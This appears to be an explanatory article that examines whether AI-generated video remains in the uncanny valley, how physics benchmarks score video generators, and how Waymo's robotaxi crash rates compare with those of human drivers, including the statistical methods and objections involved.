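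American viewers made similar complaints about *On This Day... 1776*, a series by the film director Darren Aronofsky made with Google's video generator and recorded human voices. Briefly's *China's new AI video tools close the uncanny valley for good* quotes an article in which commentators call it "a horror" and object to stiff faces and unrealistic morphing. Morphing is a continuity error, so even here eeriness was only part of what people disliked.

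Runway's *Crossing the Uncanny Valley of AI Media* (2026) makes the opposite claim, announcing that AI-generated video "has crossed the uncanny valley", though it later acknowledges that the valley hasn't disappeared. The company showed three generated short films and an advertisement to producers, actors, studio staff and others in the industry, and asked about emotional resonance, investment and story. Runway reported that everyone said the films worked. It gave no ratings, showed no filmed version for comparison, and did not list eeriness among its questions.

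When a story is good, viewers' answers to questions like these may not reveal their unease. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman give the example of the conductor in the 2004 computer-animated film *The Polar Express*. A viewer may like him as a character but find his animated face uncanny. Audience size is no better a measure of unease. Runway pointed to over 100 million Instagram views of its advertisement in 48 hours, but Aronofsky's series also drew millions of views, and the Chinese dramas have an enormous audience.

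### The face or the label

Many of the people who complained knew or suspected that the faces were generated, and that belief might itself cause dislike. *PaperTok* (2026), a study of short videos about research papers, asked participants whether knowing that AI had made the videos affected their opinion. Two-thirds of the scientists and 36.0% of the general audience reported less trust. The question was leading, though, and self-reports can't show how participants would have rated the videos without knowing. Four audience members said they hadn't known that AI was involved. The lower trust may also reflect a reasonable worry about the videos' accuracy rather than eeriness.

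*Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology* (2026) proposes that an AI label lowers liking by making what people see feel eerie. If so, a label could cause some of the unease that viewers attribute to a face, but not all of it. *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect* (2024) reports the effect at an exposure too short for viewers to reflect on how a picture was made. Most of the older experiments also used figures that were plainly dolls, robots or animations, so viewers would have learned little from a label.

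To separate appearance from knowledge, researchers would have to show both filmed and generated clips under both labels. Here are imaginary eeriness ratings on a scale from one to seven:

| | Label: "filmed" | Label: "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|
| Filmed clip | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Generated clip | 3.0 | 3.6 |

In this example, the generated picture adds 1.0 to the rating and the label adds 0.6. A study that compared only correctly labelled clips would show a difference of 1.6, but not how much came from the picture and how much from the label. In real results the two effects might not simply add together, since a label could prompt viewers to look for faults that exist only in the generated clip.

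Even this design would not detect an uncanny valley, because it lacks a clearly artificial version. The test needs at least three levels of realism, such as a filmed actor, a realistic generated copy and a stylised cartoon, all with the same script, voice, framing and lighting. Viewers should rate how "eerie" or "creepy" each clip is, since ratings of "likable" also reflect beauty and charm, and they should do so before they have time to warm to a story. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) had participants watch some clips normally and inspect others for signs of AI. An eeriness test would need the ordinary viewing first, because looking for faults makes people suspicious. Data from detection tests can't easily be used to measure eeriness afterwards. Xue and colleagues, for example, collected eeriness ratings while choosing their clips, but not in the main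 experiment.

A test would need to use each viewer's reaction to real faces as the baseline. Some autistic participants in *Uncanny or Not?* (2025) found real people uncanny, and others were more comfortable with generated or stylised faces. Averaging over all viewers would hide these differences.

### Which videos the claim fits

The claim that AI video remains in the uncanny valley is most believable for close-ups of realistic people who speak and show emotion, particularly in dramas where viewers watch the same faces for a long time. Complaints concentrate on these shots, and faces have the most ways to look mismatched. But the evidence is mainly comments and small studies, and the newest generators may do better than the ones people complained about.

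The claim has little support for landscapes, buildings and objects. Inconsistent realism didn't make objects eerie in MacDorman and Chattopadhyay's experiment, and most people will see a glass that shatters wrongly as a mistake. The claim is more plausible for animals. Runway's viewers did no better than chance at spotting generated animals, but inconsistent realism made both animals and people eerie in the experiment, so a generated dog with slightly wrong eyes could in principle unsettle someone who never doubts that it is real.

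## Finding the faults that a realistic look hides

An AI-generated clip can look like real footage and still show something impossible. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tested Runway's older Gen-3 model on a scene in which a burning match goes into a glass of water. In the generated clip, a candle appeared as the flame touched the water, and the match lit it. Every frame was sharp and realistic, and only the order of events was wrong. To find faults like this, a viewer has to check the clip for particular errors instead of judging its overall look.

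### The New York clip

In September 2026 an X user posted a generated clip of New York in 1993 and claimed that this level of quality meant it was "over for Hollywood". Many viewers praised the clip's authenticity, which came from its warm, hazy colours and background city noise. Fear's *Viral video tries to prove AI is the death of Hollywood* lists the faults: extra fingers, signs in gibberish, lookalikes walking side by side, bodies that merged into moving traffic, and two Empire State Buildings.

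Each fault calls for a different check. A viewer can catch the wrong number of fingers by counting them, and faulty signs by pausing to read them. A viewer has to follow one pedestrian all the way to the road to catch a body merging into a car. The second Empire State Building is physically possible, so only someone who knows the city would recognize it as a mistake. Fear also complained that the pedestrians walked in an orderly hive, but this is weaker evidence because real commuters can look like that too.

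A fuller audit would include checks that Fear doesn't mention. A viewer could check whether passing cars are reflected in shop windows, whether a person who walks behind a bus comes out in the same clothes, and whether the skyline stays the same after a cut.

Researchers have recorded nearly every kind of failure. In *VideoPhy-2*, Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) had people look for violations of physical rules in clips from seven video generators. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured motion, light and liquids in clips from eight newer generators.

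| Check | What to do | A recorded failure |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Look for things that vanish or arrive without a cause | A broken board appeared from nowhere after a hammer blow (Bansal and colleagues) |
| Counts | Count fingers, people and objects at the start and the end | The number of oranges changed as a person juggled (Bansal and colleagues) |
| Contact | Step through the frames in which two things touch | A tennis player passed through the net (Bansal and colleagues) |
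| Gravity | Follow anything that falls, rolls or flies | A rock sped up as it rolled uphill (Bansal and colleagues) |
| Text | Pause and read every sign and label | Gibberish signs in New York (Fear) |
| Reflections | Compare each reflection with the scene in front of it | The reflected ray was missing (Gao and colleagues) |
| Cause and effect | Check that the cause comes first | Sand flew up before a javelin landed (Bansal and colleagues) |
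| Continuity | List colours, clothes and props, then compare them after a cut | A red pool table turned green where the generated part began (Motamed and colleagues) |

Text was still a useful check in the spring of 2026. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) rates Google's Veo 3.1 at 2.17 for short text and Kling 3.0 at 2.00 for text laid over the picture, on a scale from one to five. Those ratings come from a competitor, Seedance's developers, and newer models may do better.

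For its physical checks, *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a clip one point for each of five faults it avoids: objects that move without a force, objects that deform, liquids that flow unnaturally, objects that pass through each other, and objects that float. This makes clips easier to compare, but a clip loses one point whether a spoon bends slightly or a car drives through a wall.

An audit is better at exposing a generated clip than at proving that footage is real. A person passing through the side of a car is strong evidence that a clip was generated or edited, but a clip without visible faults may be the best of fifty generated attempts. Real cameras also produce oddities, such as motion blur that seems to add a finger, so a single strange frame is weak evidence that a clip was generated.

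### Scoring physics with people and cameras

Researchers compare video generators using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. VideoPhy-2, a benchmark by Bansal and colleagues, covers 197 actions, from juggling to pole vaulting, in clips shorter than six seconds. Three people rated each clip from one to five on how well it matched the prompt and, separately, on how well it obeyed everyday physics. A clip passed if it averaged about four or more on both.

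The best model, the open-source Wan2.1-14B, passed 32.6% of the time, and 21.9% on a harder subset. OpenAI's Sora passed 23.3% of the time, though on only 60 clips. The raters also checked specific physical rules and found that the videos broke about 40% of those on momentum and on conservation of mass, but fewer than 20% of those on reflection and buoyancy.

A low pass rate on this test doesn't necessarily mean bad physics, because a clip also fails if it ignores the prompt. CogVideoX-5B passed 25.0% of the time. *Phantom* (2026) reports separate scores for the same model, 68.4 for physics and 28.9 for following the prompt. If the two papers scored clips in a similar way, most of the failed clips didn't show what the prompt described.

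Motamed and colleagues based their benchmark, Physics-IQ, on real experiments instead of opinions. They filmed 66 scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each with three cameras, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A generator receives a text description and either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds, and has to produce the next five seconds. In the domino scene, those five seconds start when the first domino has tipped but has not yet hit the second.

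Software then compares the generated clip with the real one. One of its four measures is the overlap between the areas where something moved:

overlap = area with movement in both clips ÷ area with movement in either clip

Suppose a real ball crosses 100 small squares of the picture, a generated ball also crosses 100, and 50 of those squares are the same. The overlap is the 50 shared squares divided by the 150 that at least one ball crosses, or 33%. Another measure adds timing, a third adds the amount of movement, and the last compares the clips pixel by pixel. Two real takes of one experiment differ slightly and overlap by an average of 68% on the measure in this example, so the researchers set the final score for a pair of real takes at 100.

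Google's VideoPoet scored highest of the eight models, at 29.5, but it had the advantage of seeing several frames of the real video. Runway's Gen-3, which saw one frame, scored 22.8, and Sora scored 10.0. Part of Sora's low score had little to do with physics, because it often cut to a new camera angle despite instructions to keep the camera still.

### Realism and physics

To measure realism, Motamed and colleagues showed pairs of real and generated clips to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model that can process video, and asked it to pick the generated one. Gemini picked correctly 55.6% of the time for Sora, which is close to chance, and up to 86.9% of the time for other models. Sora's clips were thus the most convincing, but it had the lowest physics score.

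Across all eight models, the researchers found no significant correlation between realism and physics (r = −0.46, p = 0.249). But with so few models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 in either direction to reach significance, so the test could easily have missed a real link. The evidence is also weaker because the judge was a language model whose explanations often had nothing to do with the clips.

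VideoPhy-2 supports the same conclusion with far more clips. Its physics ratings barely correlated with automatic scores for visual appeal (0.09) and motion quality (0.002). Neither score measures realism directly, but a developer might improve both without improving the physics.

*RigidBench* (2026) found a similar split in newer models, including Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Grok Imagine. Seedance 2.0 Fast was the best model for motion. Its objects followed the correct paths more closely than those of each model outside the Seedance family in at least 65% of matched examples. But on a standard measure of how closely the whole picture resembled the reference, both Seedance models did worse than every other model in at least 91% of examples.

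Physics tests also miss many faults, such as a sixth finger, which breaks no law of motion. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "superficial faithfulness", such as sharp pixels and a basic match with the prompt, from "intrinsic faithfulness". Its 18 measures fall into five broad categories and cover human motion, common sense and composition as well as physics.

### Scores from 2026

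Benchmarks can have faults too. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the 198 videos that Physics-IQ uses as its answers. They found unclear or wrong descriptions for 69 of them and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. One description had a paintbrush rotating on a turning platform, but in the video only the brush turned. After correcting these problems, they tested six models. xAI's Grok Imagine led with 34.8 out of 100, and Sora 2 scored 26.5. The team also changed the scoring formula, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the 29.5 from 2025.

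Their most surprising result is the drop in Sora 2's score. On the original prompts and formula, it scored 42.8 in October 2025, soon after its release, but 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. The October figure comes from a single run. Clearer prompts, which reduced unwanted camera movement, raised the April score to 25.3, still well below October's. A company can change a model without changing its name, so reports should give the test date along with the model's name.

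Gao and colleagues published the newest scores on 7 October 2026. Their 40 tasks don't need a real video for comparison, because software measures the generated clip and checks the measurements against a physical law. They chose relationships that don't depend on the unknown scale of the picture. For a ball thrown at 45° with speed *v*, under gravity *g*, the height and range are:

height = *v*² ÷ 4*g*

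range = *v*² ÷ *g*

The height should therefore be a quarter of the range, whatever the speed, and the software can measure both in pixels.

Most measurements earn partial credit according to the size of the error:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + error ÷ tolerance)

In a test of two pendulums, one might be four times as long as the other, so each of its swings should take twice as long. If both swing at the same rate in the clip, the error is 0.75, which scores about 0.21 out of 1 under the researchers' tolerance of 0.20.

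Physics makes up 85% of a clip's total score, and consistency makes up the other 15%. A language model scores consistency by checking whether objects persist and the experiment remains visible. If consistency falls below 80 out of 100, the clip gets no credit for physics. Seedance 2.5 had the highest average, 57.76, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89.

| Task | Lowest model average | Highest model average |
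|---|---|---|
| Water settling in connected vessels | 93.1 | 99.0 |
| Light reflecting from a surface | 0.0 | 96.2 |
| A ball in free fall | 18.0 | 34.5 |
| Two equal masses colliding | 5.0 | 26.1 |
| Floating ice melting with a stone inside | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| All 40 tasks | 18.8 | 57.8 |

Free fall is the clearest example of a realistic look hiding a fault. The balls stayed visible and fell, but at the wrong rate. An object that has fallen one unit after one second should have fallen four after two seconds and nine after three. Every free-fall clip passed the consistency check, but the average total score was 26.6. Since consistency accounts for 12 to 15 of those points, the average physics score must have been between about 14 and 17 out of 100.

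The task with a stone in floating ice requires a model to get several steps right. While the ice floats, it holds the stone up, and the stone displaces its own weight in water. Once the ice melts, the stone sinks and displaces only its own volume, so the water level should drop. No model received any credit for physics on this task.

Some totals are low because the clips never showed the experiment properly. Only 56.9% of clips for the hardest tasks passed the consistency check, compared with 89.4% for the easiest. The software gave animations with correct physics an average of 97.5, so it can score correct physics accurately in simple pictures. On generated clips, however, it ranked only 51.6% of pairs in the same order as a human rater. Human raters agreed with each other on only 56.6% of pairs, which suggests that many of these errors are hard to see. The test did not include Veo, Sora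 or Kling.

### Inside and outside the training range

Video generators have no built-in laws of motion. They rely on learned patterns that usually agree with physics, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). That reliance matters when a scene is unlike anything in the training videos. Outsiders don't know exactly which videos commercial generators were trained on, so for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues built small generators and controlled every training video.

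The researchers wrote a program that drew simple two-dimensional scenes: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling in a curve. They chose a range of sizes and speeds for training and made sets of 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. They then trained models of different sizes from scratch, using the same general method as Sora.

In each test, a model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the ball's speed, and generated the rest. Software located the ball in every frame and compared its speed with the correct speed. Some tests used new combinations of size and speed within the training range, and others used balls that were larger, smaller, faster or slower than any in training.

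For motion at constant speed, the 310-million-parameter model with the most data had an average error of 0.012 inside the range. The correct videos, measured the same way, had an error of 0.010, so the model was almost perfect. Outside the range, its error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data didn't reliably help there. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 to 3 million videos. A still larger model did no better.

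The team trained a model on videos of fast balls and mirrored copies of them, so that it saw balls moving both left and right. When they gave it a slow ball, the ball could reverse direction after the first few frames, although nothing had hit it. The researchers concluded that the model was copying the closest example from its training instead of applying a rule. When examples conflicted, colour mattered most to the match, followed by size, speed and shape. For example, a model that had seen only red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball.

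Results were more hopeful for new combinations of familiar objects. The team used eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, with four in each scene, which allows 70 combinations. They kept 10 for testing. People judged 67% of the test clips physically implausible when the model had trained on 6 of the other 60 combinations, but only 10% when it had trained on all 60. Training on more combinations can therefore remove many faults, as long as the new scene is a mixture of things already in the training data.

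The experiment used flat shapes and models far smaller than commercial ones, so its error rates don't carry over to Veo or Seedance. Commercial generators are also trained on so much video that most ordinary requests probably resemble their training data. Still, the result suggests that auditors should look hardest at unusual speeds and sizes, and at events that people seldom film.

### The case that generators learn physics

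Some researchers think that predicting video forces a model to learn how the world works, since it can't predict where a ball will go without some grasp of how balls move. Sceptics reply that a model trained only on video can't act on objects to see what happens, so it has trouble telling causes from coincidences. Motamed and colleagues set out both arguments and were optimistic that prediction could eventually lead to much better understanding. VideoPoet already got some scenes right, including paint smearing on glass.

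Three of the same researchers later worked on *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), which makes a stronger case for the generators. A model does a zero-shot task from a prompt alone, without special training. The team gave Google's Veo 3 a wide range of these tasks and collected eight-second clips as answers. They argued that video models could become general tools for machine vision, and compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, announced about six months earlier, to show how quickly performance was improving. In an example from *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025), Veo 3 can produce clips of a basketball bouncing downstairs that obey gravity and conserve momentum.

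It can be hard to tell which part of the system produced the answer. In Veo, as in Sora, a language model first rewrites the user's prompt, and the Veo team acknowledged that some solutions probably came from that model. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same doubt about a falling apple, since the prompt may have said that it would fall. For this reason, Rädsch and colleagues wrote prompts that describe the set-up without giving away the outcome.

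The two sides are also partly answering different questions. The Veo team wanted to show that video models can reason, and one capable model that succeeds is enough to show that. But a claim of near-human reliability depends on how often the model fails, since Veo 3 could generate one bouncing basketball perfectly and get the next one wrong.

### Why longer clips fail more often

Physics-IQ clips last five seconds and those in VideoPhy-2 less than six, so their scores say little about a scene that lasts a minute. A longer clip has more chances to go wrong. Suppose that each second is free of visible faults with probability 0.99:

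| Length | Calculation | Chance of no fault |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 0.99⁸ | 92% |
| 1 minute | 0.99⁶⁰ | 55% |
| 5 minutes | 0.99³⁰⁰ | 5% |

A five-minute clip would pass 90% of the time only if each second had about a 99.965% chance of being faultless.

This calculation assumes that a fault in one second doesn't affect the chance of a fault in the next. But generators often make a long clip in pieces, using the end of one piece as the start of the next. If a face comes out slightly too wide, the next piece starts from the wider face and may widen it further, which engineers call drift. An extra finger can also persist because the model treats it as part of the scene.

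Even mild drift makes long clips much less likely to pass. Suppose the risk of a fault is 1% in the first second and rises by a tenth of a percentage point every second. An eight-second clip would still pass 90% of the time, almost as often as if the risk had stayed at 1%, so a test on short clips would barely detect the drift. But a one-minute clip would pass only 9% of the time instead of 55%. Faults also cluster, as a car's failures do, so a minute of calm sea would pass more often than these figures suggest, and a minute of basketball less often.

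One way to limit drift is to generate more of the video at once, so that the model can compare late frames with early ones. But a standard transformer compares every patch with every other patch, so a clip ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. *PVBench* (2026) mentions SANA-Video, which uses linear attention, a method whose computation grows only in proportion to length. It also mentions MAGI-1, which is autoregressive, meaning that it generates later parts of a video from earlier ones. Autoregressive models are the most prone to drift. Developers can train them on their own imperfect output, so that they learn to correct errors, or keep supplying the opening frames as a reference.

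Film-makers can avoid much of the problem by building a scene from short shots and replacing the bad ones. If each second of video has a 99% chance of passing, a six-second shot passes about 94% of the time, so a minute made of ten such shots would take about eleven attempts on average. This calculation leaves out the work of checking that faces, clothes, props and light match from shot to shot.

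A more thorough remedy would be to store the scene separately from the video frames. *World Models* suggests basing generators on three-dimensional scenes or combining them with physics engines, the programs that calculate movement in video games. A stored model of New York would contain one Empire State Building, so an error in one frame couldn't add another to the next frame.

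## Comparing crash rates with those of human drivers

Police and road agencies have counted human crashes for decades, so self-driving cars have a firmer standard of comparison than video generators. The comparison requires only the number of crashes and miles driven for self-driving cars and for people, and most of the work is making sure that the same things are counted for both.

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. In the edition that runs through March 2026, it reported 220.6 million driverless miles and about 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.23.

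### Building the comparison

An analyst first has to choose which crashes to count. Scrapes are the most common kind, but human drivers often don't report them, and counting them reveals little about danger. Waymo concentrates on crashes that injure anyone, crashes that set off an airbag, and serious-injury crashes, in which a police report lists someone as incapacitated or killed. It includes injuries to pedestrians and people in other cars, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

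The crash reports are filed under the Standing General Order, a federal rule that requires companies to report crashes of self-driving cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo leaves out of its comparison incidents in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police records don't count such vehicles either.

Crash rates for humans and self-driving cars also need to use the same unit. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A self-driving car that also crashes once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as people if it were compared with the rate of one per 200 miles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, so the human rate was either 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles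 per million miles. Waymo correctly uses the vehicle count.

For the human benchmark, Waymo takes state crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and removes freeways. It then corrects the injury rate for crashes that people never reported, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of injury crashes:

corrected rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − 0.32)

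This correction raises the human benchmark by nearly half. Without it, the human rate in the March data would fall from 3.91 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.66, and Waymo's rate of 0.71 would be 73% below the human rate instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks, so those human rates are probably a little too low.

The next step adjusts for place, since crashes are more frequent on busy streets:

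benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

If human drivers in a city have 4 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do 30% of their driving downtown, their overall rate is 1.9. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should instead be compared with 3.1, the rate human drivers would have if they drove that mix. A fleet with 2 crashes per million miles looks slightly worse than human drivers against the 1.9 benchmark, but about 35% better against 3.1.

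The last step is to allow for luck. At the human rate, 220.6 million miles would produce about 50 serious-injury crashes, and Waymo's percentages imply that it had 3. Analysts usually model such counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. If a fleet has had 3 crashes, its long-run average over the same distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 (the 95% confidence interval). Compared with the 50 expected at the human rate, that is a reduction of between 83% and 99%. This range leaves the exact size of the reduction uncertain but rules out a rate close to the human one.

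Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes, so adding more human miles would barely change the interval. The complaint that Waymo's mileage is tiny next to the trillions of miles that Americans drive is therefore not a reason to reject the comparison.

### Results to June 2026

The newest edition, still current in late November 2026, covers 271.3 million miles through June. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark, 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 82% fewer with an airbag deployment. The serious-injury reduction has an interval of 85% to 99% and still corresponds to 3 crashes, now against about 58 expected.

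The count of 3 may rise. Waymo has to request police reports to confirm serious injuries, and it marks a crash as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. Three more confirmed crashes would reduce the gain from 95% to about 90%.

An earlier edition, at 170 million miles, reported a 92% reduction. Each edition's total includes all the earlier miles, so the editions are not separate tests, and a recent decline in safety could go unnoticed in such a large average. Subtracting the March totals from the June totals isolates the latest three months. In about 51 million miles, Waymo's cars had roughly 27 injury crashes where 161 would be expected, or 83% fewer. That is close to the long-run figure, assuming Waymo didn't revise its earlier counts.

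| Area | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, people | Serious-injury crashes, Waymo | Serious-injury crashes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1 | about 10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 2 | about 33 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0 | about 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | about 4 |
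| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0 | about 2 |

Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta than human drivers would have had. Only about 2 were expected there, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence that Waymo is safer. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, where ten were expected, which is much stronger evidence.

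Waymo (2026) emphasised how consistent its results were across cities. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said in a comment on the company's blog that this consistency supported the conclusions. Waymo's injury rates stay within a narrow range, from 0.52 to 0.86, but the human benchmarks vary more than threefold. The percentage gain in each city therefore depends largely on Waymo's estimate of how dangerous human driving is there.

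### Which crashes the cars avoid

The gains differ widely by type of crash. These are the injury crashes in the June data:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
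| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Intersection crashes account for almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided. Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the human total but nearly half of Waymo's. The gains are smaller still for crashes in which an airbag deployed. Waymo had 34 front-to-rear airbag crashes, against 57 expected at the human rate. It had 19 secondary crashes against 30 expected and 9 head-on crashes against 13 expected, but neither count differed significantly from the human rate.

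A car can avoid running into the vehicle ahead, but it has much less control over whether the driver behind hits it. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined these two kinds of crash separately in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often per mile than into the back of a human-driven car, but that difference could have been due to chance.

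Waymo's airbag data fit this explanation. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle happened 0.29 times per million miles, compared with 0.05 for crashes that set one off in the Waymo. So in most of these crashes, airbags deployed only in another vehicle, as one would expect when another driver hits a Waymo from behind.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study from Waymo's research programme covering 56.7 million miles, had already found the largest reduction at intersections. The pattern therefore persisted as the mileage grew almost fivefold. However, the public data page uses the study's method, so any bias in the method would affect both results.

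*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares the mix of crash types in federal reports on automated driving systems (ADS) with the mix in a national sample of human crashes. It does not use mileage data. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, sorted the written reports into types. The share of crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for ADS as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. The ranges cover several definitions of a crash serious enough to compare.

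A smaller share doesn't prove a lower rate, but the two are related:

ratio of shares = (Waymo's rate ÷ human rate for one type) ÷ (Waymo's rate ÷ human rate for all types)

Waymo's figures for intersections give a ratio of about 0.22 (0.04 ÷ 0.18), near the bottom of Jang's range for turning crashes. This comparison is rough because the two categories differ and Jang included other companies.

The language model classified the crash type correctly in only 74% of the cases Jang could check. Its errors made single-vehicle crashes look more common than they were, so the true share would be even lower. Jang could not use the federal records to check turning crashes directly. The model's classifications also tended to follow the operator's account of who hit whom. It identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the contact points indicated that the self-driving car was the striking vehicle. Jang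 therefore used the contact points to study rear-end crashes, and found about one in which the self-driving car hit another vehicle for every eight in which another vehicle hit it, compared with a one-to-one ratio among human drivers.

### Evidence from insurers

Insurance claims provide a different count because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Across 25.3 million driverless miles, other people made nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. These claim rates were 88% and 92% lower than those for human drivers in the same regions, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance.

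These are liability claims, so they mainly reflect crashes for which somebody held Waymo responsible. They complement the crash data, which include crashes regardless of fault. But there were only two injury claims, so the estimate for injuries is imprecise, with an interval from roughly 70% to 99% fewer. A journal has published an earlier version of the study that covered 3.8 million miles, and Waymo says the larger study is still under peer review.

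To compare police-reported crashes, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS removed minor crashes from Waymo's count instead of raising the human count to include unreported ones. They read the descriptions in the federal reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. When they weren't sure, they kept the crash in the count.

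The federal files held 1,692 records for all companies but only 977 separate incidents. About a quarter of those happened off public roads, happened under manual control or weren't really crashes, leaving 736 usable cases. The researchers judged that people would have reported 159 of these, and 64 of the 159 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, makes the fair complaint that such data are much harder to sort through than records of human crashes.

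Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The human rate is weighted by how much people drive in each city, but weighting by Waymo's miles instead would only change the 68% to about 67%.

Results were less consistent across individual cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, with an interval of about 4% to 58%. It was 3% higher in Austin, which means little because the figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles. The study also found no clear advantage for Waymo in crashes with cyclists, but there were only three such crashes.

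The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo then operated mostly in the city itself. They found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles. Applying Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise that to about 1.9, but Waymo's place-weighted benchmark is 6.71. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark but would be only about 64% below a benchmark of 1.9. The 64% figure is likely too low, because the wider area includes easier suburban streets and so probably makes human drivers look safer. Still, the gap between the two estimates is far larger than the statistical uncertainty in Waymo's injury rate. Waymo's intervals account for random variation in the crash counts but not for uncertainty about the benchmark.

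### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that Waymo designs the cars, counts their miles, builds the benchmark and announces the result. But federal law requires Waymo to report crashes, the company publishes the data behind its calculations, and journals have reviewed its method. The IIHS study is a useful outside check, and its result is in the same direction. It isn't completely independent, because it relies on Waymo's mileage and two of its three authors have written research guidelines with Waymo employees. An audit of the mileage would remove some of the remaining doubt.

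Other objections concern driving that the data leave out. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' criticism that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for a comparison before it halted freeway rides in November 2026, and none of the cities has appreciable snow. Waymo replies that both sides of the comparison exclude these conditions, so neither gains an advantage. This supports the result for city streets in mild weather but gives no estimate for freeways or snow. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer "on a limited scale" in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

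The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. People crash more often per mile late at night, so if Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night than human drivers do, the comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. This suggests more night driving, but it could also mean that Waymo's cars do worse at night, and nobody has published the mileage by time of day needed to tell.

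Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car. To account for this, the Swiss Re study used a second benchmark of human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than this newer group, so the age of the cars explains only a small part of the difference.

Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures, since fewer people can be hurt in a crash when one of the cars has nobody inside. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. In one comparison, Jang found injuries in 28% of the driverless crashes, but in 44% of those with passengers. If all of Waymo's cars had carried passengers, its injury rate might have been about 1.6 times as high. By this rough calculation, the rate on the June data would still be around 72% below the benchmark. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is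 in the car, and that crashes in which they deploy are also down, by 82%. This is a strong answer to the claim that empty cars explain the whole gain.

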